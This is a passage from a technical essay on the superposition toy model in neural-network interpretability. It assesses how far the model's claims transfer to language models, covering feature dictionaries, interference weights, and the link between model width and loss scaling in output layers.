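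The method is only partly circular, because a dictionary of moderate size should fail to rebuild a layer's activations if they were nothing like sparse sums of directions. The results so far are mixed. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but in the extreme case a dictionary could have one entry for every data point and be uninformative. Part of the error can also be predicted from the activations, so the dictionaries may be systematically missing something.

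Some of what they miss may not be directions at all. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some concepts as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all concepts this way. The weak hypothesis has good support, but several studies have found the strong one false for some models. Critics of the strong hypothesis add that a network could contain working variables that correspond to nothing in the input, such as a count of how often it has repeated a step. It could also have skills that no single direction represents. The toy model cannot help to show whether language models have such variables or skills, because its input consists entirely of features and its only task is to reproduce them. It could be right about a language model's features and still leave out much of what the language model does.

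Even checking the method requires knowing the features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on a toy model. In one case, a single dictionary entry lined up almost perfectly with two features, because their directions were opposite, with a cosine of −0.9998. The entry was active whenever one of the features was and never responded to the other, so a test based on geometry alone would have wrongly counted both as recovered. In the dictionaries with opposite pairs, by contrast, two entries appeared to stand for one quantity. Someone who counted entries would get the number of features wrong in both cases, and would notice only if they already knew the features.

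Even with a list of features, it can be unclear whether a network computes in superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a dispute about a 50-neuron network whose task is to compute 100 functions of sparse features. Bhagat and colleagues argued that the network mostly exploits a term that mixes the features instead of computing in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then showed that a loss based on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, does lead to computation in superposition. They have also disturbed the activations of large language models and found evidence that the models correct errors in particular features. Such experiments are promising because they may not need a complete list of features.

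### Interference weights

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses the toy model's equations for a different purpose and names a target. It examines the table U = WᵀW, which gives the strength of the connection from each input feature to each output. On this reading, the toy network stands for a simple circuit that should pass each feature on unchanged. Only the connection from each feature to its own output helps the circuit do this. The others are interference weights, which exist because the features overlap.

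The target is the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023. Its features raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens through weights that correspond to the entries of U. In a toy network with 100 features, 20 dimensions and a density of 0.02, the distribution of weights resembled that of a transformer feature for Hebrew text. When Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks from different random starting points, the useful weights were large in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar pattern.

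Unlike most claims from 2022, this one has a target and a matching of parts. But Olah and colleagues adjusted the toy network to get the resemblance, stopping its training early because an undertrained network looked more like the transformer. The simple network also failed to reproduce a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) whose useful weights and interference weights overlap in size. A more complicated network with 128 features and 16 dimensions did better, but the match did not last to the end of training. The resemblance shows that interference could have produced the transformer's patterns. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat all their claims with low confidence.

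A test would have to identify interference weights in the transformer itself. One definition classifies a weight by how much the loss changes when someone removes it. A model with 10 million features would have 100 trillion weights, too many to remove one at a time, but Olah and colleagues think researchers could test a small number. They might use a measure that is easier to compute, such as the size of the weight, to sort a thousand weights into useful ones and interference. If removing the supposed interference weights then raised the loss as much as removing the others, either the measure or the interpretation would be wrong. Researchers could repeat the test with other measures to find out which.

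### Whether vague targets are a fault

Defenders of the toy model can reply that vague targets are normal in a young field. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* calls interpretability "arguably pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers have not yet agreed on basic concepts and methods. Sharkey and colleagues note that even confused concepts can be useful in practice, and the idea of superposition motivated the search for dictionaries. A strict target in 2022 might also have discouraged later uses of the toy model, such as the work on interference weights.

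This is a convincing defence of exploration. Researchers can build variants of the toy model and search for pentagons before anyone has defined a feature. They may also change the target after a failed test, as long as they test the new claim too. For instance, after the experiments with experts, someone could restrict the phase-change claim to dense networks and predict sharp borders for untried activation functions.

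But a successful exploration does not confirm a claim about language models. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. The four observations from 2022 are a good reason to look for superposition in a particular language model, but not to assume that a dictionary of that model's features is complete. Someone would need to know that it is complete before using it to rule out deception.

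The defence also gets weaker as evidence accumulates. In 2022, researchers knew little about how language models arrange their features. They have since found features arranged in circles and clusters, so anyone who now applies the toy model's geometry to language models should be able to say which features and layers they mean. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) is that specific about a different claim, which it tests on the output layers of language models.

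## A claim with a stated target: output layers and model width

As language models get larger, their loss falls roughly as a power of their size. Researchers disagree about the reason. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore attribute much of the effect to superposition. They used the toy model to work out how loss should depend on a model's width, the number of dimensions in its residual stream, and compared the result with four families of language models.

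They meant the toy model to represent one part of those networks, the output layer. This layer contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the model's final hidden vector, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The smallest GPT-2 model has 50,257 tokens and a width of 768, or about 65 tokens per dimension. Anyone can read these vectors from the published weights, so counting them doesn't require searching for features.

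### Two regimes for the loss

Liu, Liu and Gore used the 2022 network with n = 1000 features and varied its width m from 10 to 100. The i-th most common feature was active with probability proportional to i^(−α), so a larger α makes the frequencies more uneven.

In the original experiments, the amount of superposition depended mainly on sparsity. Liu, Liu and Gore instead controlled it through weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Strong decay removes most of the overlapping directions, while negative decay pushes every direction towards length one. Their experiments therefore show how the loss behaves if a language model has superposition, but don't explain why it would have it.

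With strong decay, the network stores roughly the m most common features and ignores the others. Each ignored feature adds to the loss in proportion to its frequency, so the loss depends on the total frequency of the features after the m-th:

L ∝ Σᵢ₌ₘ₊₁ⁿ i^(−α) ≈ m^(1−α) / (α − 1)

The approximation holds if α is greater than 1 and n is much larger than m. In this regime, which Liu, Liu and Gore call weak superposition, the loss follows a power law only because the frequencies do. At α = 1 the sum is roughly ln(n/m), which falls slowly as m grows. With n = 1,000, widening the network from 10 to 100 dimensions only halves the sum, from 4.6 to 2.3.

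In strong superposition, every feature has a direction of substantial length, and the loss comes from interference, which grows with the squared overlap (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)². The overlap between two unit vectors is the coordinate of one along the other. Since the squares of a unit vector's m coordinates add up to 1, the squared overlap between random unit vectors averages 1/m. The loss therefore falls as 1/m, so widening the network from 10 to 100 dimensions cuts it to a tenth. This holds for a broad range of fairly even feature frequencies, but the loss falls faster when the frequencies are very uneven.

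Guo and colleagues later found that the 1/m law only starts at the critical width, where every feature gets a direction. If an average of E features are active at once, this width is proportional to E ln(n/E). For 10,000 features with 50 active, that expression comes to about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor of order one. Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from features without a direction, and extra width helps little. Well above it, the loss is approximately

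L ≈ (2σ²E² / nm) ln(n/E)

where σ² is the variance of an active feature's value.

### Matching the parts

The test on language models uses this matching:

| Toy model | Language model |
|---|---|
| Feature | Token |
| Number of features n | Size of the vocabulary |
| Weight matrix W | Output layer |
| Hidden dimension m | Model width |
| Feature frequency | Token frequency |

This claim is much more definite than those of 2022. The number of features per dimension was the hardest property to fill in for a similarity score, and here it can be calculated with one division. The toy model and the output layer also both have more vectors than dimensions and read out each item with a dot product, which are the properties the derivation uses most directly.

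The mechanisms of the toy model and a language model are less alike. Several features can be active at once in the toy model, but exactly one token comes next in text. A language model computes its hidden vector in many layers that the toy model lacks. The toy model uses a ReLU and squared error, while a language model uses softmax and cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the model gave to the correct token. On Weisberg's account, these differences matter because the claim is about what happens when developers change the width.

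On the DEKI account, the toy model denotes the output layers of particular families of language models. It exemplifies two inverse relationships with width, one for squared overlaps and one for loss. The key keeps the exponents and discards the coefficients, since nobody expects a network trained on synthetic numbers to have the same loss as GPT-2. This key is much stricter than one that keeps only the direction of an effect, because a loss that fell as the inverse square root of width would contradict the imputed claim.

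### What the overlaps add

Liu, Liu and Gore examined models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model width. Because the measurements were noisy, the researchers didn't fit an exponent.

Taken alone, this result is weak evidence for any effect of training, because an output layer of random numbers would produce it too. Training also can't lower the mean squared overlap much below its value for random vectors. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, the mean is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), a limit known as the Welch bound. With 50,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the bound is 0.000224 and random vectors give 0.000244, about 9 per cent more.

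The average could have been much higher, though. Suppose the 50,000 vectors formed 100 equally large clusters, and any two vectors in the same cluster had a cosine of 0.9. About 1 per cent of all pairs would then have a squared overlap of 0.81, and these pairs alone would raise the average to 0.008, more than thirty times the random value. Extra width would hardly reduce it. Related words could plausibly have similar vectors, but the measurement rules out clustering this strong. The loss argument needs token vectors to be spread out widely enough for extra dimensions to reduce their overlap, and the measurement confirms that they are.

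But an average over more than a billion pairs is weak evidence about the pairs that matter most. The overlap between "Monday" and "Tuesday" probably affects predictions far more often than the overlap between "Monday" and a fragment of computer code.

### What the loss adds

The loss is a stronger test. Part of the loss, such as that due to the unpredictability of text, doesn't depend on width. Liu, Liu and Gore therefore fitted the loss as a power of m plus a remainder, with a single exponent for all the models, and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would then reduce the width-dependent part by 47 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for an exponent of 1.

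The gap of 0.09 is slightly more than twice the stated uncertainty, so whether the prediction succeeded depends on how accurate an exponent derived from a toy model should be. The fit also has 18 free parameters, most of them remainders for different combinations of model family and test text, and subtracting a different remainder changes the apparent exponent.

Still, the measured exponent clearly fits strong superposition better than weak. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law with α close to 1, and token frequencies are similar. For that α, weak superposition predicts the slow logarithmic decline, while strong superposition predicts a decline close to 1/m.

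This argument depends on matching features to tokens, because people can count tokens. If the features were abstract properties of text, nobody would know their α. If that α were 1.91, weak superposition would also give an exponent of 0.91, and we could not use the loss to distinguish the regimes.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, describe the mainstream view as tracing the power law to the data. On that view, some skills or features are much more common than others, and a model learns the common ones first. Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts may be right at different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens and the exponents depend on the data. Later, the predictions become sharply peaked and the exponents no longer depend much on the data. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs verification.

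### The missing transformer layers

The toy model has nothing that corresponds to the layers between a language model's input and its output. Developers usually make wider models deeper too, so a fit to width alone may credit width with the benefits of depth. Suppose the loss has one term for width and one for depth ℓ:

L = c₁/m + c₂/ℓ + L₀

If every model in a family has the same ratio r = m/ℓ, the first two terms combine to (c₁ + r c₂)/m. A fit to width would then give an exponent of 1 even if c₁ were zero and the output layer contributed nothing to that scaling.

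The authors answer that width limits how well a model represents things and depth limits how well it transforms them, so the toy model needs to account only for the width term. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, using about 200 reconstructed data points from Chinchilla, a set of models that vary in both width and depth. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. Their explanation for the depth term is that most middle layers make similar small corrections, whose errors partly cancel.

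This is the best support for the width claim so far, because it removes the most obvious confusion and brings the exponent closer to 1. But Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues did not derive the sum of separate terms from first principles, and they neglect terms in which width and depth interact. Other model families give weaker support. Liu and Gore found the Pythia models consistent with both inverse laws, but they fitted three coefficients to only six models and call the width and depth evidence less conclusive than their evidence on training time. In the Farseer family, depth is exactly proportional to width, so a fit cannot distinguish the two terms.

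The inverse laws also imply that, for a given number of parameters, loss is lowest when a model's depth is proportional to its width. Since a transformer of width m and depth ℓ has roughly 12m²ℓ parameters, the best depth grows as the cube root of the parameter count. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) tested 152 shapes of language model and found that the best depth grew as the parameter count to the power 0.46. With 100 times as many parameters, the best model would be 4.6 times as deep under the cube root and 8.3 times as deep under the 0.46 power. The two results may be compatible, because the 0.46 exponent describes one training recipe and the inverse laws hold only for large, well-trained models. They do show that the relation between width and depth is unsettled.

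### Squared error and softmax

The change of loss function could matter even more than the missing layers. In an appendix, Liu, Liu and Gore argue that cross-entropy loss is also proportional to 1/m, because small overlaps increase the loss in proportion to their squares.

A simple case shows when this works. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, and each of 50,000 other tokens has a score of 10 times the overlap between its vector and the correct token's. If the overlaps are random, they add about 0.035 to the loss at a width of 1,000 and 0.017 at a width of 2,000, so doubling the width halves their effect. But the model could also double the length of its hidden vector, which would raise the correct token's score to 20 and reduce the entire loss at a width of 1,000 to about 0.0001.

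*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that even two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token in every context its correct probability, to any desired precision. This result doesn't carry over to the toy model, which has to reproduce the value of each feature and not just pick the right one.

In real text, several tokens are often plausible, so a model that kept lengthening its hidden vector would become overconfident. This limits how far the model can lengthen the vector and makes the 1/m argument reasonable. But the argument then depends on an assumption about the scores of trained models, which the overlaps alone don't establish.

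### Rival explanations in the same layer

Researchers have two other explanations for why a narrow output layer could raise the loss. The older one, the softmax bottleneck, is that the model computes all its scores from a hidden vector with only m entries, so it cannot produce every possible set of probabilities over a much larger vocabulary. This overlaps with the superposition explanation, because in both the loss comes from fitting many tokens into few dimensions.

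An experiment in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) counts against both. Izzo took about 84,000 strings from the training data of the Pythia models and recorded how often each possible next token followed them. He then fitted an output layer with 2,560 dimensions, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The fitting procedure could choose the hidden vectors freely, without a transformer having to compute them. The result matched the recorded frequencies far better than even the largest trained Pythia model did.

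So for these strings, an output layer of that width can make much better predictions than the models do. Overlap in the output layer doesn't by itself make the observed loss unavoidable, and the cause may lie in how the earlier layers produce the hidden vector. The evidence is not decisive, because a Pythia model makes about 300 billion predictions during training, and 84,000 strings may be much easier to fit. Izzo leaves open whether the fit would remain good with more strings.

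Godey and Artzi propose that the output layer mainly limits learning. During training, the error signal for every token passes back through the output layer to the rest of the network. In several families of language models, they found that 95 to 99 per cent of the signal's size is lost on the way. To isolate the effect, they trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with the same transformer layers, but restricted the output layer to different numbers of dimensions, from 32 to 4,096. The loss fell with each increase in dimensions. The least restricted model matched the final loss of the most restricted one with a sixteenth of the training data.

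This is stronger causal evidence about the output layer than any comparison between model families, because the layers below stayed the same. But it doesn't distinguish between the explanations. Restricting the output layer to D dimensions also confines the token vectors to D dimensions, so their overlaps rise to about 1/D and the superposition account predicts a higher loss too.

The explanations predict different effects of longer training. If narrow layers mainly slow learning, the gaps between the eight models should shrink. If overlaps cause the loss, the gaps should settle at values that fall roughly as 1/D. Liu and Gore's work on Pythia gives some support to the overlap explanation. They separated the loss that further training would remove from the loss that would remain, and the removable part followed nearly the same curve in models of all sizes. If narrow models learned more slowly,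 their curves should have been higher. But the remaining loss was extrapolated separately for each model, and this could have hidden some of the difference between the curves.

Fixing the output layer wouldn't necessarily settle the question either. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) treats limited expressivity and the compressed error signal as separate problems, and adds a second path that eases both. If a model with such a path does better, the improvement could come from easing either problem.

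### Which claims carry over

The evidence supports some transfer claims much better than others:

| Transfer claim | Support from this work |
|---|---|
| Output layers have more token vectors than dimensions | Certain, by counting |
| Squared overlaps between token vectors fall roughly as 1/m | Good on average, but nobody has shown it for the pairs that matter most |
| The width-dependent part of the loss falls roughly as 1/m | Good for the models in these studies |
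| Overlaps between token vectors cause that fall | Plausible, with serious rivals |
| Middle layers store more abstract features than they have dimensions | None |
| Features form pentagons, or switch abruptly between arrangements | None |

In their survey, Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that the work supports one reading of the output layer but doesn't identify what makes loss depend on size throughout the network.

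The fifth claim matters most to interpretability researchers, because the features they look for are not tokens. In the slides for their conference talk, Liu, Liu and Gore call tokens "atomic features" and describe the matching as a "naive mapping". This description is fair, and it limits the conclusion, because a language model could pack its 50,000 tokens into 4,096 dimensions at the output and still use fewer than 4,096 abstract features in its middle layers.

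Some follow-up work considers features other than tokens. Guo and colleagues suggest reversing the inference and using a model's loss and critical width to estimate how many features natural language has. They also report that Sarkar and Deka trained small models to imitate a larger language model and found that the loss has a floor when the width is below a critical value of the form E ln(n/E). If estimates of the number of features agreed with counts from another method, they would bear on the fifth claim. Guo and colleagues caution that nobody has yet verified whether their own results extend to other architectures and losses.

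Matching features to tokens also lets researchers test the claim that rare features get a smaller share of a dimension than common ones. For an open model with public training data, they know every token's vector and can count how often each token occurs. They would need to allow for very rare tokens, whose vectors hardly change in training and may stay close to their random starting values. If common tokens still had no larger share than rare ones, the claim would fail for output layers.
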